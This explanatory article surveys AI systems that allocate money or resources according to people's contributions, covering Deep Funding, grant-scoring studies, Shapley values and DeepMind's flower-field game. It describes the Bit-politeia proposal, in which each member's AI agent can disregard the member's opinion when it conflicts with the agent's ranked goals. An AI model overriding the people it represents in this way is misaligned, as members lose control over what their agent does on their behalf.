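# AI Systems That Reward People for Contributing to Society, and Their Risks

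## What is an AI system that rewards people for contributing to society?

Some institutions use AI to judge, or help people judge, how much each applicant has done for others, and hand out money, computing time, data or public benefits accordingly. These institutions are using an AI allocator, a system that divides a limited resource among people or projects with AI doing some or all of the work. The aim is usually to encourage prosocial conduct, meaning action that benefits others or the public at some personal sacrifice. A person's or project's contribution is the benefit to others that the system credits to them.

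Such systems already exist in several forms. Optimism, a blockchain network, has paid developers for past work that others found useful. Kaito, a crypto company, paid people based on an algorithm's rating of their social media posts. Google DeepMind has had AI divide a shared pot among players in laboratory games. Research funders judge, score and pay in much the same way, and they have tried out AI more openly than most. But they mostly fund proposed work, while rewards for contribution pay for work already done, which is called retroactive funding.

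### The five steps

An AI system that rewards people for contributing to society records what they do, judges that record against a criterion (a rule or standard for what counts as a contribution), turns the judgement into a score, and rewards them according to the score. Someone then revises the criterion, and the process repeats.

A system can reward only conduct that is recorded, which favours a programmer, whose work is fully logged, over a neighbour who looks in on three elderly people every morning and leaves almost no record. AI can extend what is recorded. For example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark automatically tracks the outputs of the research it funds, according to *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026). People still choose what to collect, and because records rarely capture the benefit itself, they usually choose a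 proxy, a measurable stand-in such as hours, downloads or votes.

An AI judge, a model that reads evidence about people or projects, can produce the score. Deep Funding, for instance, has used competing AI models to divide credit among open-source software projects. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how staff at the Stanford University funder built a set of AI agents that wrote literature reviews and analyses for every application. A final agent then compared applications two at a time, in over a thousand pairings, and explained each choice. Humans set the rules for the comparisons and made the final decision.

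The Stanford team turned judgements into scores using Elo ratings, the method that ranks chess players by whom they beat. Another method is to ask a model for a mark several times and take the average, as *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) did with 2,267 British grant applications. The choice of method matters because models tend to give high marks, bunched together. In one funding call of 524 proposals, the human reviewers' marks averaged 4.37 out of 6, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.82. The marks from Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, averaged 4.70, with a standard deviation of only 0.29. If both sets of marks follow a bell curve, a pass mark of 4 would reject about a third of the proposals on the reviewers' marks and about one in a hundred on the model's. The study therefore used only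 the rankings.

People have objected to the use of AI at the payment step. In September 2026 CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, let an AI tool reject half the proposals in a funding call before any human had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After protests, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). The Spanish foundation La Caixa also uses AI to pick out weak proposals, but a human checks the rejections. So at this step people decide how much money to give out and whether the AI's score is final or only advisory.

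A board, a legislature or a vote of members usually decides whether to revise the criterion, and AI can help the people deciding see what a change would do. A fund could use AI to test a new criterion on past cases before adopting it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) oversees the British government's research funding. Its *Improving the funding service* announces a similar trial, in which UKRI will run AI on past applications and compare the AI's conclusions with the decisions people made.

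### Contribution among the other ways to divide things

Contribution is only one reason to give someone a share. The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" for the study of how institutions such as draft boards, transplant teams and admissions offices divide scarce goods and burdens. Each institution makes its own rules, and a rule that seems just in one may not suit another.

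The computer scientist Sanmay Das brought this literature to AI. His *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2022) separates three principles. An institution can give to those with the lowest welfare beforehand (greatest need), those who will have the highest welfare afterwards (best outcome), or those whose welfare will rise the most (greatest gain). Transplant lists often follow need, selective schools follow best outcome, and battlefield medics follow greatest gain. Other institutions use queues, quotas or lotteries. Elster's lecture *Taming Chance* mentions hospital administrators who may allocate kidneys by lot. Markets allocate by price where society has not ruled them out.

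All three of Das's principles concern what the good will do for the person who gets it, whereas a reward for contribution depends on what that person has done for others. Such a reward is closer to merit, which Roth (1993), in *Local Justice (book review)*, lists among Elster's criteria. Contribution can even affect access to medical care. Roth notes that Singapore presumes everyone is willing to donate organs and gives those who register an objection only secondary access to transplants.

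Who gets rewarded depends heavily on the principle the system uses. Suppose a public computing centre has 1,200 free hours, and four applicants each ask for 600.

- A volunteer who maintains free software for hospitals has 50 of the 100 contribution points, already gets 500 hours through an employer, applied third and could pay $3 an hour.
- A student has 10 points and no other access, applied first and cannot pay.
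- A start-up has 10 points and 400 hours elsewhere, applied last and could pay $5 an hour.
- A tutoring charity has 30 points and 100 hours elsewhere, applied second and could pay $1 an hour.

| Principle | Volunteer | Student | Start-up | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (shares follow points) | 600 | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| Equal shares | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Need (bring all four up to 550 hours) | 50 | 550 | 150 | 450 |
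| Queue | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Lottery (two winners) | 600 or 0 | 600 or 0 | 600 or 0 | 600 or 0 |
| Price | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Contribution, after 200 hours for everyone | 400 | 240 | 240 | 320 |

The volunteer gets twelve times as much under contribution as under need, and the student's share falls from 550 hours to 120, though the four applicants are the same in both rows. The contribution row also depends on the figures 50, 10, 10 and 30, which someone had to choose. A judge who valued tutoring more than software maintenance could swap the volunteer's and the charity's shares without changing the formula.

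### Who gets scored, and what they stand to lose

A score can attach to a person, a project or an AI agent, with different risks for each. Scoring people is the most dangerous, since a low score can affect one decision after another about the same person. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability. The models ranked need rather than contribution, but they compared cases in pairs, a technique similar to Stanford's. The rankings changed from one run to the next, differed between models and disagreed with the official vulnerability scores. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores, which were not very good predictors either.

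A project that gets a low score loses funding, and its members lose the weeks they spent applying, but they keep their standing and can usually try another funder. CRANE could correct its mistake by rereading the proposals.

AI agents can cause problems in these systems because they act quickly and there can be so many of them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to pay one another for help with tasks such as scientific research, perhaps in their own currency, with a blockchain (a shared ledger that is very hard to alter) recording who deserves credit. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for a human to step in. The owner of a poorly rated agent may lose out, because more capable agents negotiate better deals for the people they represent. One owner can also run many copies of an agent and pose as many participants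 to collect extra votes or rewards. This is called a Sybil attack, and agents make it easier because copying an agent is much easier than inventing a person.

How much the recipient depends on the share probably matters more than any of this. An allocator may pay a bonus on top of a secure income, or it may put a condition on something people need, as some rules in Medicaid (the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes) and in Australian welfare do. The computing centre's 120 hours are an annoyance to the student. In 1960s Seattle, the committee that decided who would get kidney dialysis, later known as the "God committee", relied heavily on judgements of social worth, and patients it judged to contribute little could be refused treatment and die. Das cites a later account that traced those judgements to economic status and to the members' own values. The last row of the table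 shows one protection, an unconditional floor, which is a share everyone receives whatever their score.

### Two proposals

In January 2026, Xing Yang published *Bit-politeia*, a design for a community that rewards scientific research and uses AI agents as judges. Yang wants to replace the usual journals and committees because he or she thinks they let established researchers accumulate advantages. Each member must act through one AI agent, which puts world science first, then the community's prosperity, then the member's own interests. The agent can disregard a member's opinion that conflicts with those goals.

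The agents are organized into groups of 3 to 25 across ten levels, and each group elects one to three core agents who also join the group above. The agents chat, debate proposals and regularly rate one another's character, expertise and reliability. These ratings are combined into a reputation, and an agent with a high reputation is more likely to be elected. To reward a piece of research, an agent proposes it to its group, and the other members judge its value and suggest an amount. The figures pass up through the levels until the top group sets the final amount. The author is paid in a new currency, the Stater, and the award is recorded on a blockchain.

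Staters are worth only what members will trade for them, so generous awards would cause inflation. To address this, Yang proposes pricing classic discoveries as benchmarks, and suggests that the first batch of awards could begin with an evaluation of the Bit-politeia design itself. Yang reports no trial of the mechanism but thinks it could extend to every level of social and economic life.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research organisation, has proposed an AI coordinator that would interview people about what they find meaningful, identify what is missing from their lives, and spend money on that. After small trials with 12 to 20 people, the coordinator would divide $20,000 among 200 participants, and the researchers would compare the results with what people buy for themselves. Although this looks similar to a system that rewards contribution, participants would not have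 to do anything for anyone else to get a share, so in the table's terms it is closer to need.

A later version, described in *LLM Market Intermediaries*, rewards event organisers for the good they do, although participants get money for what they lack. Each participant has $100, which the AI spends on social events, and the organisers are paid only if participants report a meaningful experience. In August 2025, Klingefjord and Edelman (2025), in *Looking for testers for a Social App*, were recruiting people to try an app that suggests activities with friends, and said the contracts would come later. As of April 2026, the Institute's list of posts included no results from the pilot.

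### The case for building them

The argument starts with public goods, such as clean air or free software, which benefit people whether or not they pay. The volunteer in the computing example may save hospitals a lot of money and earn nothing from it. *Market Intermediaries* (Klingefjord and Edelman, 2025) attributes this partly to the cost of measurement. Sellers charge for what is easy to count, such as hours or subscriptions, because checking whether the customer's life got better costs too much. Payment by result already exists where checking is cheap. For example, some airlines pay for maintenance according to whether the aircraft can fly on schedule. AI could make checking cheap in many more places by interviewing people about what helped them. A reader commenting on the post fairly objected that results also depend on things the seller cannot control, such as whether a gym's members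 train.

The second complaint is about committees, which are slow and getting slower. Twelve research funders received 57 per cent more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Their reviewers also disagree a great deal. In Thelwall and colleagues' data, the average correlation between two reviewers of the same proposals was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Gemma 3 27B, averaged over ten tries, did only slightly worse than another human reviewer, as its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19. Its correlation with the funding panels was much lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. Panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, which may explain some of their agreement. The model was given only two sections of each application.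 Leading models would probably do better, since this one was small enough to run offline on a secure machine.

The Stanford team's results are more encouraging. Their system ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. In a test on more than 200 past applications, it did as well as generalist reviewers at identifying those that eventually won funding. But the test measured how well AI can reproduce Stanford's past choices, not whether the funded projects did more good than the rejected ones.

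More evidence also doesn't settle how to weigh it. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) put 20 language models in charge of a simulated community and found that most favoured total output even when it led to severe inequality. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models preferred stricter fairness rules than people do, but also acted more selfishly. These results are hard to reconcile, which may be because the tasks differed. Both studies found that the framing of a question could change the models' answers, which is worrying in a system that decides who gets paid.

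### Gaming, capture and value lock-in

Gaming means raising the score without making the contribution it is supposed to measure. Yang worries about members who fabricate valuable research results, since others may discover the fraud only when they fail to repeat the experiment. Yang proposes heavy penalties and barring members from spending the reward until others have checked the work.

People can distort a measure without committing fraud. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops working well when people use it as a target. Roth's review describes an example from organ transplants in the United States. Patients gained priority for time on the waiting list, which was a reasonable proxy for how sick they were because most patients get sicker as they wait. Doctors then began listing unborn fetuses so that the babies would already have waiting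 time at birth. Many of these fetuses were not getting sicker, because the mother's circulation compensated for the defective organ. Waiting time became a worse proxy for sickness, organs went to different patients, and the authorities had to rewrite the rule.

Capture happens when parties who profit from the result control the criterion, the judge or the votes. In Bit-politeia this would take a majority of the seats in various groups, which Yang considers hard to get, partly because every discussion is public. It looks easier given that the community does not check who its members are. Someone could register enough agents to fill a group, and their discussion would look in the public records like a lively debate among strangers.

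Value lock-in occurs when nobody can in practice change the criterion for social contribution, even if people come to think it is wrong. Members of Bit-politeia can amend its ordinary rules by vote, but nobody can amend its basic rules. One basic rule requires all activity to serve the purpose of rewarding scientific researchers. Members who later decided that teaching or nursing deserved equal credit could not change that rule. Yet Yang cites Goodhart's law in the introduction to argue that criteria for social contribution have to keep changing, because people eventually learn to game any fixed one.

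## Can a contribution to society be measured?

An AI allocator can reward contribution only if someone can work out how much each person contributed. The most natural test is a counterfactual one, in which the judge imagines the same events without that person and credits them with the difference.

One way to measure a person's contribution is to ask how much benefit would be lost without them. Suppose a driver brings vaccine to a remote village and a nurse injects it, and the vaccinations are worth 100 to the people there. Neither could do it without the other, so each is credited with 100, and a fund that paid on this basis would owe 200 for a benefit worth 100. Now suppose two nurses come instead, each with enough vaccine for the whole village. If either had stayed at home, the other would have vaccinated everyone, so each is credited with 0, even though the village was vaccinated. If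 both nurses responded by staying at home the next year, the village would lose the whole 100.

A free software package may have one maintainer whom nobody could replace and ten who could cover for one another. If each is credited with what would be lost without them, the credits may add up to more or less than the package's value. These credits also depend on guesses, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a given person. To credit a nurse, for example, a judge has to guess whether the health service would have sent someone else.

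### The Shapley value

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint result that always adds up. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with what he or she adds to the group already there. Then average over every possible order of arrival. For a group of n people the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

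Here φ(i) is person i's credit, v(S) is the value that a group S would produce on its own, and s is the number of people in S. The sum runs over every group without i. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The nurse and the driver each average 50 across the two possible orders of arrival, because whoever arrives first adds 0 and whoever arrives second adds 100. Two nurses also average 50 each, because the first to arrive adds 100 and the second adds 0.

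| Case | One person alone | Both together | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 0 | 100 | 100 each | 50 each |
| Either enough | 100 | 100 | 0 each | 50 each |

People who contribute identically get the same credit, and someone who never adds anything gets none. But a driver without whom nothing would happen gets the same 50 as a nurse the village could have done without, so a fund could not use these numbers to identify the people it most needs to keep.

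The rule can also reward a Sybil attack. If the driver registers as two drivers, one for each half of the road, three registered people are necessary and each gets 33.3, so the driver collects 66.7 instead of 50. One of the two nurses could do the same by registering twice.

The biggest difficulty is finding v(S), because the judge needs the value of every possible group. Two people can form three groups, ten people can form 1,023, and 45 software projects can form about 35 trillion. A computer can sample the orders of arrival at random, but someone still has to know what each sampled group would have achieved. The village story supplied those values, but nobody knows what the internet would be worth with a random half of its software missing.

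### Buterin's smaller question

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a way around this. Ethereum runs on free software, much of which uses other free software, called its dependencies. According to *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), an overview by Gitcoin, a platform that runs grant rounds for public goods, judges in Buterin's scheme decide how much of the credit for project Y belongs to project X, which Y uses, rather than how much X did for humanity.

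Shares of credit for Y must add up to 100 per cent, so the double counting disappears. The judge also needs to know only about Y and what it uses. A juror splitting the credit for the vaccination day between nurse and driver would probably say half each, without thinking about how much vaccination is worth to the world.

A large network still has thousands of such questions, too many for people to answer carefully. Buterin's scheme, Deep Funding, therefore has AI models answer them all and people check a sample. Its supporters' slogan is "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", according to a project volunteer's *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025).

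### Deep Funding step by step

The organisers first draw a graph of which projects depend on which. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta call the top of the graph the target node, its direct dependencies seed nodes, and their dependencies child nodes. Each link has a weight, the share of credit that passes along it. Each seed node also has an originality score, the share of credit it keeps for its own work. The paper suggests 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language designed to use little outside software, and 0.2 for the Brave browser, which builds on Google's Chromium.

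Anyone can then enter a model that proposes weights. Jurors see pairs of projects, choose the more valuable one in each pair, and say how many times more valuable it is. The organisers compare each model's ratios with the jurors' ratios and pick the model with the smallest error. In the original contest, they took the logarithm of both ratios and squared the difference, so a model's ratio was penalised equally for being double the jurors' ratio or half of it.

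Suppose a donor gives $1,000 to a hospital records service, the target node. The service uses a records program and an encryption library, and the records program uses the same library. Model A gives the program 60 per cent of the credit and the library 40 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. Model B gives them 70 and 30 per cent, a ratio of 2.33. A juror says the program is worth three times as much as the library. A's error is (ln 1.5 − ln 3)² = 0.48 and B's is (ln 2.33 − ln 3)² = 0.06, so B wins. Both models give the program an originality of 0.8, so it passes 20 per cent of its money to the library.

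| | Model A's weights | Model B's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Program receives | $600 | $700 |
| Program passes to library | $120 | $140 |
| Program keeps | $480 | $560 |
| Library ends with | $520 | $440 |

If the juror had said 1.5 instead of 3, Model A would have won and the library would have received more than the program. In a real round with enough answers, many of them would share that influence.

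### What the contests of 2025 and 2026 produced

Buterin put up $250,000, including $170,000 for the projects. The first Ethereum graph had about 40,000 links. The organisers began with smaller exercises. In a warm-up contest, 15 entrants built models to predict how much money projects had received in past funding rounds, according to Deep Funding's own summary. In a similar contest, 11 models forecast how a $1.5 million Gitcoin round would divide its money. The best had an error of 0.016, against about 0.04 for random guessing, according to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*. That model predicted fairly well how donors and voters would divide the money, but their division may not match what the projects contributed.

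The trial run that paid out, in late 2025, covered only 45 repositories, which are online stores of a project's code. Jurors made about 650 comparisons, though published counts range from 628 to 700. The organisers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, reports that 30 model builders entered and that the winning model's weights set each project's share of the money. Forty-five projects make only 990 possible pairs, which a committee could have compared in a few weeks, so the trial hardly tested whether a few judgements can guide thousands of decisions.

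The volunteer's analysis covers the first 611 comparisons, made by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of Ethereum's main projects, they chose the same winner 63 per cent of the time. For the much more varied software further down the graph, they agreed 89 per cent of the time. Jurors choosing at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. The two figures rest on only 60 and 28 pairs, and chance alone could move the first by about 12 points either way.

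The 89 per cent also looks less impressive given what the jurors were comparing. Allan Niemerg, who rebuilt the jurors' app, writes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the early comparisons of dependencies largely failed because the lists mixed vital code with formatting tools and test software. He thought the task absurd. Most people can see that a cryptographic library matters more to Ethereum than a program that tidies up code, so a jury's agreement on this does not help a funder very much.

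The jurors' estimates of how much more valuable one project was than another caused more trouble. The median juror said one project was worth five times the other, but when Niemerg fitted a single set of weights to all the answers, the median ratio was only 1.8. A ratio of five splits $100 between two projects as $83 and $17, while a ratio of 1.8 splits it as $64 and $36. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs, and Solidity ended up with roughly a quarter of all the funding in the fitted weights, which the app gave the juror no way to see.

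A few people therefore had a lot of influence. Gasquez, a contestant, analysed 407 of the comparisons in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. Some 78.5 per cent of the pairs had been seen by only one juror. Removing the most influential juror, who had made 17 comparisons, changed the projects' weights by 33.5 per cent on average, while removing the next most influential changed them by 5.5 per cent.

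Gasquez also had nine language models make 612 comparisons of their own. These led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without juror data, and adding the jurors' comparisons did not improve the score. This could mean that the models judged much as experts do, or that the experts' answers were too noisy to add anything. Gasquez also found that a simple mathematical fit to the published comparisons, without AI, would have finished in the top three, so AI was optional at this scale.

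The organisers made many changes for the next round, which had $350,000 to give to 98 repositories. To help choose the participants, they used the winning model from the trial run to pick the top 80 of 201 candidates. They then removed inactive projects and apps by hand, and added those from the trial run and their own project's repository.

The organisers also replaced the contest with a prediction market to divide the money. Traders buy and sell tokens that pay out according to the weight the jurors eventually give each project, so the price is a forecast of the jurors' verdict. Yeung and colleagues explain that under the old rules, a builder could enter several models and collect the prize for whichever did best. In the market, traders lose money on bad guesses and can stick to the projects they know. A drawback is that the amount of cash the organisers put into the market affects the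 final weights. Prices barely move if they put in too much and swing wildly if they put in too little.

Jurors got a new app with AI summaries of each project, which they liked, and a button for skipping pairs they knew nothing about. The organisers also opened the jury to anyone with an Ethereum name (a registered username) and let a three-person committee reject poorly argued judgements. Despite publicity from Buterin, only about 20 people completed the process in roughly three months. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation. He suggested that no project should get money until someone connected with it had done the evaluation. This would produce more judgements, but many would come from people with a stake in the outcome.

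Niemerg had an AI model search each project's code, discard dependencies the project did not really use, and suggest weights for the rest. The maintainers then corrected the weights, usually in about four to seven places. This is much less work than ranking 70 packages from scratch, and the AI usually found the most important ones. One maintainer raised a package's weight because of upcoming work that the AI had no information about.

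Showing jurors figures suggested by AI makes them a poorer check on AI. In the 2026 contest thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few of the suggested figures, and so built a model guided mainly by the suggestions. Another contestant's model got 60 per cent of its predictive power from a package's rank in the same AI list. A model can score well in this way by predicting the AI that made the suggestions. The main projects have a similar problem, since the app showed jurors a recommended answer that drew on weights made by Gasquez, who had been a contestant. Niemerg invited other model builders to supply recommendations too, but none had done so.

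The latest results are provisional. Two weeks before the model contest closed on 19 June 2026, the organisers released jury weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. A contestant called Achankun copied those weights, gave the other 48 repositories almost nothing, and took first place on the public leaderboard with nearly zero error, according to Achankun's entry in the same thread. The organisers had withheld other judgements for the final ranking. They planned to publish all the evaluations and fix each repository's share at the end of Gitcoin's next grant round.

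### Agreement with jurors

Achankun concluded that "the best model is the jury itself", which fairly describes what the error score rewards. A model wins by predicting what jurors will say, so if they all overlook something, a model that accounts for it scores worse.

Yeung and colleagues assign each project a true weight, which they say "cannot be measured in practice", and treat the jurors' average verdict as the true weight plus a bias. They expect the market to help, because traders who do not know who the jurors are cannot predict the bias and have to bet on the true weight. This seems optimistic. The trial run's comparisons are public, so traders can learn what Ethereum experts tend to favour without knowing who the jurors are, and they will make more money by betting on the bias than against it. The market can average out individual jurors' errors, but traders have no incentive to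 correct a bias that the whole jury shares.

There is also no outside measure of success. In separate notes, also called *Deep Funding*, Gasquez points out that nobody has said what result would show that the scheme works better than the alternatives. The formula that turns comparisons into weights also greatly affects who gets paid. In the pilot, it gave 30 per cent to the repository of proposals for improving Ethereum, which jurors thought unreasonable. Optimism tried measuring how much people use each project, but this raises other problems.

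### What the graph leaves out

A dependency graph can find software that popularity votes tend to miss because few people see it. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) notes that maintenance is often unpaid, although the condition of one library can affect many others. It also notes that other funders, such as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, support this kind of basic software.

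However, the graph records that people use a library but little about who maintained it this year. To try to address this, the 2026 round excluded repositories with no changes in the past three months, which keeps out abandoned projects but also penalises software that works and needs no changes. Prevention is even harder to measure. A maintainer who fixes a security hole before any thief finds it leaves only a two-line correction, a much smaller record than if they had missed it and spent a month on repairs. Dissent may leave no record at all, because a developer who talks colleagues out of a harmful feature produces no code for the graph to link to.

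People in Ethereum have raised similar complaints about *A Roadmap for Funding Ethereum's Open Source Infrastructure*, in which sejalrekhan97 and devansh76 propose that Ethereum businesses give 2 per cent of their revenue to the software they depend on. One reader replied that testers, teachers and community organisers are hard to capture in a dependency graph. Another objected that a fund which looks only at past data will fund only past work. The proposal never claims that the graph covers everything, and the graph may well be a reasonable tool for software. If it were used for society in general, however, it would miss a neighbour who visits elderly people, because neither the neighbour nor the people visited have a software repository.

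Even within software, dependency links are a poor guide to what experts value. Anas compared how central each of the 98 repositories is in the dependency graph with the weight the jury gave it, and found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13). Jurors gave the most credit to the programs that run Ethereum and to its written specifications, which few other projects import. They gave only moderate credit to a cryptographic library that 26 other projects use. Either the jurors undervalue libraries or the graph misses much of what matters. The error score cannot show which, because it treats the jurors' weights as correct.

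### The value of the root

In the hospital example, the program and the library receive the same shares of the $1,000 whether the records service saves lives or loses patients' files. The scheme divides credit on the assumption that the target node is valuable. According to Gitcoin's *About This Round*, the organisers of the 2026 round wanted to support repositories "that are valuable to Ethereum". Someone who thinks Ethereum does more harm than good would regard the best-funded projects as the most harmful, and comparing the projects with each other would not settle that disagreement.

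Someone also has to decide how much money goes to Ethereum and how much to, say, malaria research. Buterin's smaller question leaves this to the donors. One could put a node called "humanity" at the top of the graph and have jurors compare the two, but this would bring back the question Buterin wanted to avoid.

One developer has tried to measure contributions directly. An app entered in the contest thread uses an AI to search the web and estimate what share of the world's GDP each user is worth, then divides donations accordingly. Users can read a summary of the AI's reasoning and vote to ban cheats, but it is unclear what a juror could compare the estimate with. Self-assessment is unlikely to help. In describing the app, the developer suggests that a mathematical theory he or she invented is as important as group theory, one of the foundations of modern mathematics.

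### Are small comparisons more reliable?

Supporters of Deep Funding can accept most of this and still reply that every fund has to judge contributions somehow, and that people are better at comparing two similar things than at judging one thing's value to the world. For example, a juror can say whether Solidity matters more than Remix without being able to say what Solidity has done for humanity.

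The agreement figures support this where the differences are large. If one project in each pair really is better and jurors make their mistakes independently, 89 per cent agreement implies that each juror is right about 94 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent agreement implies about 75 per cent. But jurors who share a blind spot could agree just as often and be wrong.

The advantage of comparing projects over scoring them one by one is hard to find when the projects are similar. Thelwall and colleagues' grant reviewers marked each proposal on its own. If marks follow a bell curve, their correlation of 0.24 means that two reviewers would put a random pair of proposals in the same order about 58 per cent of the time. Deep Funding's jurors agreed on the order of a pair 63 per cent of the time in the volunteer's analysis and 60 per cent in Niemerg's. This comparison is rough because grant proposals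 and software differ. A proper test would ask the same jurors to both score and compare the same projects, which the Deep Funding trials did not do.

Gasquez also found that no juror had ranked projects in a circle, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This is weak evidence of consistency, since the median juror made only 12 of the 990 possible comparisons and had few chances to contradict themselves. The multipliers were less consistent. A juror might say that A is three times as good as B and B twice as good as C, but A only twice as good as C, rather than six times.

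Jurors seem fairly good at ranking very different projects but poor at judging how far apart they are, and the payments depend on both. The organisers considered dropping the multiplier but kept it because they feared that without it the money would spread too evenly and reward projects for splitting into several repositories. Gasquez suggests fixing the sizes of the shares in advance and having people judge only the order. That would use the judgments jurors seem to make well, but whoever fixed the sizes would decide how much more the first project gets than the fiftieth.

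## Do rewards for contribution make people contribute more?

Even a fund that could measure every contribution exactly would need to know whether paying for contributions produces more of them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from games where contributions are easy to measure, because players make them by moving a slider and a computer records the amount. Google DeepMind has run several of these games with an AI dividing the money.

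### The flower field

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game, first made public in 2024, in which four strangers share a field of 200 flowers. Each round, the allocator (called the "manager" in the game) hands out flowers, and each player decides how many to keep and return. Kept flowers become coins worth 0.8p each. Returned flowers multiply by 1.4 and go back into the field, which can hold no more than 200 and never recovers if it empties. The games lasted 40 rounds, but players did not know this, and they earned money only up to a randomly chosen round, so they had little reason to plan on keeping more flowers at the end.

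If all four players keep 29 per cent of every offer, the field stays full indefinitely, because the other 71 per cent grows back to the full amount. Each player then collects about 14 coins a round, or roughly 570 over the game. But a player can earn more in the short run by keeping all 50 flowers of the first offer and letting the others replenish the field.

The researchers wrote their simple allocation rules as versions of one formula:

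share(i) = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c(i)/C

R is the number of flowers in the field, c(i) is what player i returned in the last round, and C is what all four players returned together. The weight w runs from 0 to 1. At w = 1 everyone gets the same share, at w = 0 each player's share is proportional to what they returned, and at w = 0.5 each player gets the average of these two amounts. In the first round, the shares are always equal.

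Suppose everyone receives 50 flowers, and Ruth returns 30, Omar 20, Lena 10 and Karl none. The 60 returned flowers grow to 84, and the next offers depend on w.

| | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the first round | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Returned | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Next offer, equal (w = 1) | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Next offer, mixed (w = 0.5) | 31.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
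| Next offer, proportional (w = 0) | 42 | 28 | 14 | 0 |

Under equal shares, Ruth gets back only 0.35 of a flower for each one she returns, so she has an incentive to copy Karl. The proportional rule fixes this by giving each player back 1.4 times what they returned, as long as the field is not full. What each player gets back then depends only on their own contribution, as with a private savings account.

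Karl loses out because he has no flowers to return, so his next share is also zero, as is every share after that. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap, and compare it with cuts to unemployment benefit that leave people too ill to find work. Players could fall into it without being selfish, because they could return only whole flowers. Anyone offered less than one flower had to keep it and was out of the game.

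### What happened under each rule

In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, 40 under each of three simple rules and 40 under an allocator the researchers had trained. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in the coins players kept, from 0 when everyone has the same to close to 1 when one person has nearly everything.

| Rule | Games that lasted to round 40 | Games that kept all four players | Gini coefficient |
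|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained allocator | 65% | 35% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

Groups under the proportional rule, which rewarded contribution, kept more coins in total than groups under equal shares, and their fields lasted longer. But they did so by losing people. In the typical game, several players dropped out early and left the rest to tend the field. Inequality was low under equal shares because most of those groups had emptied the field and had nothing left to share. The mixed rule gave out half the field as an unconditional minimum, and 70 per cent of its games still ended with no flowers.

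The trained allocator produced about two and a half times as many coins as the proportional rule. The table gives two figures for the games in which it kept all four players because the researchers' wording is ambiguous. They write that 65 per cent of games lasted and that "55% of these" kept everyone, which would be about 14 of the 40 games. But 55 per cent of the 26 games that lasted is not a whole number, while 55 per cent of all 40 is exactly 22, so they may have meant all the games. The mixed rule kept everyone in 12 games. If the lower figure is right, the trained allocator did better than the mixed rule mostly by producing more coins rather than by keeping more players.

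### What the trained allocator did differently

Training an allocator on live players would have taken far too long, so the researchers collected 537 games played by people and trained neural networks to imitate them. The allocator then practised on these virtual players by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. Its reward was the total number of coins that players kept, regardless of how equally the coins were divided.

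When players stopped returning flowers, the allocator usually gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It was harsh when the field was low and shared more equally as the field filled up. Its offers predicted players' next returns better than they reflected previous ones. Koster and colleagues interpret this as coaxing. It could also mean that the allocator had become good at identifying players who were about to cooperate, which they list as another reason for its success.

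A neural network is hard to explain to the people it pays, so the researchers looked for a simple rule that behaved similarly. They kept the formula but let the weight depend on the size of the field:

w = (R/200)^22

The researchers chose the exponent of 22 by trying many values on the virtual players. It makes the rule almost purely proportional until the field is nearly full: w is 1 with 200 flowers, 0.32 with 190, 0.10 with 180, and about 0.002 with 150. In the example, Karl still gets practically nothing from the 84 flowers. But if the other three return everything for three rounds, the field grows to 118, then 165, then 200, when everyone gets 50, including Karl. The researchers found that the wait was important, because players who came back to a small offer could not properly take part.

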